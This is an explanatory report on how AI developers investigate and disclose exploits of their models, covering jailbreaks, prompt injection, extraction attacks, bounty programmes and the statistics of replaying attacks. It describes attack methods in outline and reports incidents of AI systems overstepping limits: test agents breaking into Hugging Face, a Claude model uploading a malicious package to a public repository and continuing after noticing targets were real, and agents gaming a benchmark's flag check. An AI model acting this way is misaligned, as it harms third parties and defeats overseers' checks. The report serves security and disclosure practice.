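# How AI developers analyse real exploits of their systems and decide what to disclose

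## What counts as an exploit against an AI system

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model combined with ordinary software. The company that runs it sets rules for what it may do, such as not helping anyone build a chemical weapon and not showing one customer's files to another. An exploit is a working method for making the system break such a rule. Academics, hobbyists, paid testers and criminals all look for exploits. Once a developer learns of one, its staff have to reproduce it, find the part that failed, judge how much harm it could do, repair what they can and decide whom to tell. Software companies have done this work for decades, and AI developers have adopted most of their vocabulary, though it only partly fits AI systems.

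### The parts of a deployed assistant

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's testing, includes the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. The assistant is built around a model, which consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The developer also places a system prompt before every conversation, giving standing instructions in plain language about the assistant's role and limits. Some companies try to keep theirs secret, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes its own.

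When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the software fetches the messages and pastes them into the same text as the system prompt and the request. Emails, web pages and files that enter this way are called retrieved documents. The model may also have tools, which are functions it can call to send a message, search a database or run code. The page that displays its answer may turn text into clickable links or load pictures from other websites. A request for an outside picture can carry private text to whoever owns the picture's web address.

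Many developers add safeguard classifiers, separate models that check requests or answers and block those classified as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities released in June 2026. Anthropic set them to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin. When they block a request, an older model answers instead. Access controls and later monitoring of conversations provide further protection.

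Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that two products built on the same model can have quite different weak points, for example when one reads email from strangers and the other only writes poems.

### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Microsoft's testers found one in a model that accepts pictures as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal acts but often complied when the instructions were inside an image, which the testers put down to insufficient safety training. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, but developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of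 universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where someone else hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses an AI assistant to score CVs. A candidate adds invisible text telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. In Microsoft's email example, a scammer's message plants a malicious link in the summary, and the damage depends on what happens when the user clicks it. Many specialists call planted instructions "indirect" prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include hostile text that users type themselves.

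Extraction attacks take training data or weights out of a model. Models memorise some of their training text, and in 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to print stretches of it, including personal contact details, by asking it to repeat a word endlessly. ChatGPT was refusing such requests by that December, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). Anyone who obtains a full copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through the interface that any paying customer uses.

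Other exploits use ordinary software flaws that would be just as serious in a product with no AI in it, such as a faulty login check that lets one customer open another's account. Several developers accept reports of such flaws but exclude jailbreaks from the same programmes, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. Whether anyone reads a report can therefore depend on how the attack is labelled.

Real attacks often mix these kinds. One Microsoft operation used prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had, used another to make the model write a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private user data. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also passed through several parts of the product. The US standards agency's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves: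 disrupting a service, corrupting its output, exposing private information or misusing the model. It lists prompt injection under all four.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

An exploit is something a person does, and engineers from different fields have different names for the condition that makes it possible. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, because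 safety engineers use the first word and security professionals use the second.

A security team would classify the email assistant's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's message as a vulnerability. The scammer's message that successfully uses this flaw is the exploit, and if a user loses data as a result, that is an incident. The FLARE-AI form sorts reports in much the same way. It includes early questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

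What counts as an exploit under that definition depends on the developer's policy, and policies differ. Vassilev and colleagues list the extraction of a system prompt among privacy compromises, but Anthropic does not regard it as a cybersecurity risk and does not try to prevent it. Searching for software bugs is a harder case because defenders and attackers both need to do it. For Fable 5, Anthropic says it aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find, and to tolerate the rest. Whether an answer breaks the rules therefore depends partly on what competing models can do at the time. What an exploit gives an attacker beyond the tools already available is called capability gain, and it is a major factor in the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic and its partners proposed in 2026.

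### What an internal red team does

Most large developers have an internal red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find and understand weaknesses. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Its members start with a harm that could plausibly result from a product, then work out how someone might cause it. They act as malicious users and also as ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Simple methods worked as well for them as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

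Other organisations define red-teaming differently. In *Organization Matters* (2025), practitioners at outsourcing firms described it as a simulated attack that looks for technical risks, while others stressed catching harmful content in advance and likened it to content moderation. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a model unless they know what the team was looking for.

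Before release, the search for exploits is open-ended, and its result describes how much testing was done. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic reported more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This is useful to know, but it doesn't rule out exploits that nobody tried.

After an exploit surfaces, the team can focus on one method and ask whether it works, which versions it affects, what it gives an attacker that they could not get elsewhere, and whether the fix stops the whole technique or only one prompt. When Anthropic investigated a reported bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, its staff checked whether weaker models could produce the same results, trained a new classifier on the behaviour, and measured how often it blocked the technique. By their count, it did so over 99% of the time. The published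 description of this work comes from Anthropic itself, as is usual for internal investigations.

### Where coordinated disclosure came from

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The period before publication is called the embargo. The practice goes back to 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, showed how exposed the early internet was. The US defence research agency DARPA then paid for a group to coordinate responses, according to a 2000 newsletter by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in a University of Fribourg chronology. That group became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, it has since acted as a go-between for people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them.

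Vendors could ignore vulnerabilities that were reported to them privately. In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post vulnerabilities. README's *From subversives to CEOs* calls it a major node of the "full disclosure" movement. Supporters of full disclosure argued that vendors acted only when vulnerabilities were made public, while opponents argued that publicity helped criminals before users had any protection.

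CERT/CC tried a compromise. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that, from 9 October 2000, CERT/CC would publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. Part of its reasoning was that, without a responsible route to publication, people who found flaws would go public to coerce the vendors. Route Fifty (2000) judged that the policy did not resolve the underlying dispute, because many IT professionals did not trust vendors to fix holes voluntarily.

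The standard deadline for disclosure became 90 days, and its best-known enforcer is Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for bugs in widely used software. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Under the present rule, the details become public at 90 days if no fix exists, or 30 days after a fix that arrives in time. A vendor about to ship a patch can get 14 more days, and a flaw that attackers are already using gets only seven days. By July 2025, 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities had gone public without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and they cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of Google's name on the report, but they refute the fear that a fixed deadline would mostly leave users exposed.

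Other practices and standards developed around the embargo. A CVE is a public identifier for one known software vulnerability, and CVSS is the standard 0 to 10 scale for severity. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith researchers will not be punished for testing a system.

The 90-day custom still holds, but it is under strain because AI finds ordinary bugs faster than people can fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of patches for 629. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a maintainer who works under a 90-day maximum embargo, described his projects' processes as "bursting at the seams".

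### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

AI developers wanted something similar for their own models. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that they warn one another of risks and remedies, using coordinated disclosure as the precedent. But machine-learning flaws had already proved awkward to handle under the older system for software. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a weakness in a malware detector made by Cylance. CERT issued a public note about the weakness, but it never received a CVE. AI flaws differ from software flaws in four ways.

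Attacks on a model succeed only some of the time because the model usually generates text with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail twice and then succeed. Testers therefore measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. A conventional exploit normally either works on a given version of a program or does not.

Flaws in AI systems often can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. Programmers can stop SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, by writing queries that keep commands and data apart. David C argues that a language model has no such boundary to enforce, so prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, attribute the wider problem to models being shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, which makes their flaws hard to pin down and sometimes easy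 to exploit.

One technique may work on rival products because developers build their models in similar ways. In an early example, CERT/CC warned that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights, could be fooled by inputs designed to do so. Because this affected many vendors, CERT/CC had no single one to notify.

Providers make most fixes on their own servers. CERT/CC observes that companies selling software as an online service can often repair it quickly for most customers, while makers of embedded devices may have to replace hardware. Hosted AI models are like online services because users get a server-side fix without installing anything. But if a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

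## How developers learn of an exploit

A developer may learn of an exploit from outside researchers, people seeking a bounty, testers brought in by the company or a government, or its own monitoring of traffic. The source affects how much staff can do with the information. A stranger may send one screenshot and forget to name the model. The company's own records hold far more detail, but staff have to find the attack among an enormous number of ordinary conversations.

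### Reports from outside researchers

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually looks for the company's disclosure policy, a page that sets out what outsiders may test and where to send the results. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked how many AI companies have one. They took 264 vendors from product lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard file in which a website can name its security contact. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Of all the vendors, 40% ran paid bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address.

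Only 48 vendors, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build their own models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% lacked a reporting channel. Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Every mention of unauthorised access to data was in scope. Prompt injection was in scope in ten mentions and out of scope in four, while jailbreaks were in scope in three and out of scope in eight.

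These counts are small, and they describe vendors' written policies, which may differ from what vendors do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI. Companies were also changing their policies quickly, and more than fifteen revised the AI parts in the first eight months of 2025. Still, only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, which made up 41% of the reported incidents that the researchers matched to these vendors. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41%.

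The largest developers mostly separate jailbreaks from other security reports. In the May 2026 terms of its general bug bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers and asks people to report them by email instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) has a similar exclusion but gives a different email address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page also has a web form for universal jailbreaks that produce information about biological threats. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, partly because developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Anthropic promises to acknowledge software reports within three business days, but it hasn't made clear whether this applies to emailed jailbreaks.

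OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty on Bugcrowd for misuse and safety problems. It excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat facts anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* says that the company's safety and security teams both triage the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* adds that staff may move a report between the safety and security programmes. This should matter to people who report flaws, because they would otherwise have to guess which kind of problem OpenAI will consider their finding to be.

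Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty programme and relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools in 2026. The thumbs-down button let them label an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and could not track the complaint. Google also has a form for legal complaints, but warns that filing one does not guarantee any action. Neither the button nor the form has a place to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

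SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes "model issues" from its bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is a single case, but the report plainly deserved an answer.

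### What a triage team needs to know

Staff who triage incoming reports have to decide whether each one is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, which affects the laws that apply. For example, "Claude" can mean any of several model families and versions, with or without extended thinking, used on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside products such as Cursor. The system prompt, tools and classifiers can differ between these, so a jailbreak that works in one place may fail in another. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name, but the other details have to go in a free-text box, if there is room for them at all.

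The full transcript matters because a model's answer depends on all the preceding text, and the last prompt may not work without the messages that led up to it. Settings matter too, because changing the amount of randomness or switching on a tool can change the answer. Many attacks work only some of the time, so it also helps to know how often the reporter tried. Several developers asked for a reliable way to identify the exact session, which would let staff retrieve the conversation from their own logs instead of relying on the reporter's copy.

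Longpre and colleagues gathered these requests from 49 people at 32 organisations in mid-2025. They also compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd was the shortest, with 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had the longest, with 53 fields. Recipients wanted more detail, while security researchers warned that too many compulsory fields would put people off reporting. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

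Three of the 12 systems (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database) let people report anonymously. Nine provided a way to make a report public. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the competitors' models could have the same flaw. They built a tool, FLARE-AI, partly to send one report to several recipients. Anthropic has since closed the programme they examined and moved its reports to the general bug bounty.

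Sometimes a reporter can't safely send the full evidence. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even when a model generated them and the person only wants to report the problem, yet few of the systems offered any guidance on this. If a model gives weapons instructions, a careful reporter will redact them, but then an expert at the company can't judge from the report how dangerous they were, and somebody has to run the attack again.

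### Paid bounties

Bounties for jailbreaks are recent. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process in August 2024 for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. That month Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard system it had not yet released. A later round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000.

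The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now set the top reward at $35,000. Researchers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. They have to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Triage then involves much less guesswork, because staff already know which model and safeguards the person attacked. The terms name only biological threats, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the programme as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

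OpenAI sets a similar task. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) originally offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to five biology questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat, in the desktop version of the company's coding tool, without setting off moderation, so OpenAI would pay the full reward only for a method its automated checks had missed. OpenAI has since turned this into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward to $50,000.

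Programmes like these produce well-documented answers to a narrow question, and they can also show how much effort an attack takes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports on a public contest in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Four teams shared $55,000. One got through every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline universal one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic would have learned from a single bug report that a universal jailbreak existed, but the contest also showed roughly how many people had tried and failed. These figures come from HackerOne, which has an interest in making such contests look useful.

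Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that covered AI flaws and had public reward information. Twenty used the same pay scale for AI flaws as for ordinary software flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

Anthropic runs its cyber jailbreak programme very differently from its biology one. On 30 June 2026 it announced that researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, and that it was creating a team to monitor its key submission channels around the clock. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay researchers, but they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

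Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the programme opened just after US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The timing supports this explanation, but the subject matter may also have played a part. A software owner can patch a hole that a jailbroken model finds, whereas no patch can be issued against a published method for making a pathogen. Security researchers also have decades of practice in publishing flaws safely, which Anthropic cites when explaining why it lets Fable 5 look for some vulnerabilities.

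Anthropic and OpenAI publish at least part of their terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account is the source for the entries on Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, on NDAs at OpenAI, and on the terms of the Fable 5 programme.

| Channel | Jailbreaks in scope | Top reward for a jailbreak | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general bug bounty | None; the company takes them by email | None | For software flaws, a reply in three business days and publication at an agreed time |
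| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | By application, with an NDA that still applies after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid | Open to anyone, no NDA, publication at an agreed time |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, from GPT-5.6 on | $50,000 | Private, with an NDA |
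| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Those with a demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Case by case | No reward for rude language or easily found facts |
| Google | None; users can leave feedback in the product | None | No acknowledgement or tracking |
| Meta | None | None | No concrete route for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | None; the company takes them by email | None | Bounty limited to conventional security flaws |

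### Contracted testers and government institutes

Developers also have outside specialists attack their models, mostly before release and on a version that may differ from the one customers use. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, does this for many leading companies. Its testers know whom to contact when they find something, which most independent researchers do not. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on a particular result. These testers may give a developer its most expert information, but people outside the company can rarely find out how it responded.

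Governments have become involved as models have grown better at hacking. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the original and revised safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic reports that the researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no attack success rate. The company has since promised officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It has also promised that its technical staff will work with the government's testers. Officials can also learn of an exploit from someone other than the model's developer, as they did when Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

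### Monitoring the company's own traffic

Testers show what a skilled person can do on purpose, but a company has to look at its traffic to find out what people are actually doing with a model. Anthropic uses classifiers that act during a conversation, as well as what it calls offline monitoring, which means reviewing past use for patterns of misuse. Stored conversations can supply much of what an outside report tends to lack, including the exact model, the settings and every message. They can also show whether the same account tried the technique before.

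Interpreting the records is harder. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, make many of the same requests as criminals. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and neither is visible in the text of a prompt. A blocked request is also weak evidence of an attack because of the safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers. If the model answers, the company may never learn whether the user did anything with the result. It also cannot see how people use a model whose weights they run on their own computers.

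The most worrying jailbreaks may also be the hardest to detect, since a method that gets past the classifiers may not trigger an alert. This is one reason monitoring and bounties work well together. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring systems among the aims of its closed bounty. When a participant reports a successful jailbreak, staff can check that person's traffic to see whether the monitoring systems flagged it. Without known attacks of this kind, a company has no good way to estimate how many attacks its monitoring misses.

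Some developers publish accounts of the misuse they detect. Piao and colleagues welcome OpenAI's reports on malicious use, but want companies to share data that outside researchers can analyse themselves. The companies choose which cases to describe, so their reports can show that a kind of misuse happens but not how common it is. Anthropic has promised to give the US government its threat reports before publishing them.

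Other evidence of misuse never appears in a company's logs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the militant group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. A developer might spot the prompts but would struggle to tell from them who the user was and what the user intended.

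### The dispute over secrecy and grading

Participants in Anthropic's closed bounty may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part. Without the company's consent, they may not disclose the test questions, the design of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both writers have a stake in the matter because they find and report jailbreaks themselves, but the companies' own statements largely confirm the terms they complain about.

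They object mainly that the secrecy has no end date. A traditional embargo expires, and while it lasts a researcher can still privately warn other affected companies. Under these NDAs, it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic may tell OpenAI that ChatGPT has the same problem. Anthropic's policy for ordinary software flaws expressly allows such warnings, and the company says it will never try to restrict them, but the terms of its closed programme don't include the same promise.

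The restrictions may also drive away people who could help. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why researchers would accept a gag to tell a company about its own faults. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints, and one who was interested in the work said signing an NDA was a lot to ask. These comments don't show how many good testers stayed away, and the companies couldn't easily count them either.

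There is good reason for secrecy while a jailbreak still works, because anyone who reads the prompt can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful one on social media. Participants in the closed programmes also see test questions and learn about the safeguards, both of which could help an attacker. The case for secrecy is harder to judge once the company has made a fix. The fix may miss a close variant of the technique, and the original may still work on a rival's model, so publishing the full prompt could still do harm long afterwards.

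But this is a reason to withhold the prompt, not to hide the fact that a jailbreak existed, and it is also a reason to tell the rival. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Their proposal would keep most of the protection that secrecy gives the public, and it is hard to see what safety purpose the broader ban serves.

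The other complaint is about grading. Anthropic decides at its sole discretion what a jailbreak is worth, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. A researcher who thinks the grade is too low can't see the rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have an incentive to give findings low grades, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show how often this happens, and an outsider could hardly find out because the submissions are under NDA.

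They want developers to publish rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A rubric for biological weapons could reveal something about which details matter most. Appeals to an expert bound to secrecy would avoid that problem. They also suggest that an independent clearinghouse could eventually take over the grading.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because they are hard to fix, and confidentiality has little to do with the decision. A bounty works best when an engineer can fix the flaw that someone has found, but Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI has made a similar argument about model flaws in general, though it now pays for some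 jailbreaks.

The point about the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when they get weapons instructions, because the victims are other people. On feasibility, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 report lends this some support because it was ready in about two weeks, though it also blocks more innocent coding requests. Google is probably right that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, but a developer can still block a particular one that produces weapons instructions if somebody has a way to report it.

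## Reproducing an attack and reconstructing what happened

Staff learn from a report or an alert that an attack appears to have worked at least once. They then have to reproduce it under controlled conditions or use records to reconstruct what happened. Both depend on evidence that can disappear within days.

### Preserving the evidence

To replay an attack on a chatbot, staff need the details that triage teams ask reporters for, plus any retrieved documents and tool results the model received. They also have to preserve the exact versions of the model and its classifiers, because developers update these often and an attack that fails on the current version may have worked on an earlier one.

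Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, leave much longer records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that most of the transcripts had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' workspaces had erased recent activity. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

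Stopping an attack can also make it harder to replay. When OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage, so the evidence survived. After the intrusion, OpenAI encrypted the main model involved and restricted access to it, which was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company. As a result, METR could not run the model to test whether it would do the same thing again, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.

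### How many tries a replay needs

Because a model's answers are partly random, one replay proves little. Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try. The chance of seeing it work at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 2% of the time, staff who try it 50 times have about a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. They would need 149 tries for a 95% chance.

When every try fails, the useful question is how high the success rate could still be. By convention, statisticians take the rate at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

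p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails on all n tries, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. An attack that fails 100 times in a row could therefore still have a success rate of about 3%.

| Number of tries | Chance of seeing an attack that works 2% of the time | Highest plausible success rate if every try fails |
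|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 87% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

An analyst who tries a reported prompt once and gets a refusal has too little evidence to close the report, because the same prompt may work on another try. Even if an attack works only 3% of the time, an attacker who automates 100 tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

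These formulas assume that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the others, and that each has the same chance of success. Real tries often break these assumptions. A developer may change a classifier halfway through the test. If only some accounts get the vulnerable version of a product, an attack could fail 100 times on the tester's account and work every time on someone else's.

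Repeating an attack from the same few starting points causes a similar problem. When Anthropic re-ran one of its models from chosen moments in a long transcript, extra samples from the same moment added very little precision because their results were closely correlated. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent tries is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tries per starting point and r is the correlation between them. With ten starting points, ten tries at each and a correlation of 0.5, 100 tries are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. If all of them failed, the attack's true success rate could still be around 15%. Staff therefore learn more by varying the session, the account and the day than by repeating the same starting point.

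A single run can also make a model look safer than it is. During a test, an internal Anthropic model attacked a real company's systems and stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic re-ran the model from the same part of the transcript, and the model kept attacking in most of the new runs. Anthropic concluded that the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

### Reducing an attack to its essentials

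A working jailbreak often contains a lot of unnecessary text, because attackers keep whatever was there when it first worked. Staff can shorten it by deleting one part at a time, rerunning the rest, and keeping each deletion if the attack still succeeds. The shortened version gives them a better idea of what to fix and a compact test for the repair.

Programmers shorten an input that crashes a program by deleting parts of it, and they usually need only one run to test each deletion. Staff can shorten an attack on a language model the same way, but they have to compare its success rates with and without the deleted text. If removing a sentence lowers the rate from 30% to 20%, they need roughly 290 tries of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a large difference takes far fewer tries, so it makes sense to remove big blocks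 first.

Deleting one part at a time also goes wrong when either of two parts is enough for the attack to work. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when a television series will return. One document contains a planted instruction to answer with a certain date, and another states the same date as a fact. Removing either document doesn't change the answer, so both look irrelevant. Testing each part alone misses parts that only work together. If one document says Alice is taller than Bob and a second says Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone leads the model to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Staff who want a minimal attack have to try parts in combination.

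Developers can also add information to a transcript to see what would have stopped the model. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic cut the transcript at chosen points, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue.

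Adding evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they were, but barely changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic also inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

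Anthropic infers that the model kept going largely because it had already started. The experiment fits this explanation, but the replays were not exact. Another Claude model made up the tool results in the longer runs. Each replay also started partway through, after the first model had already acted, so it can't show whether the model would have got into the same situation from the beginning.

### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

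Before staff can calculate an attack success rate, they have to decide what counts as a success. Sometimes a program can check for it, for example by searching the output for the wrong answer a planted instruction was meant to produce, or by searching the log for emails sent by an agent that was not supposed to send any.

Even a mechanical check may measure the wrong thing. In ExploitGym, the cybersecurity benchmark that OpenAI's agents were taking before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent must prove it broke into a program by retrieving a secret string called a flag. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. The agents didn't use such flags because they believed the scorer would also inspect their method, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that inspection.

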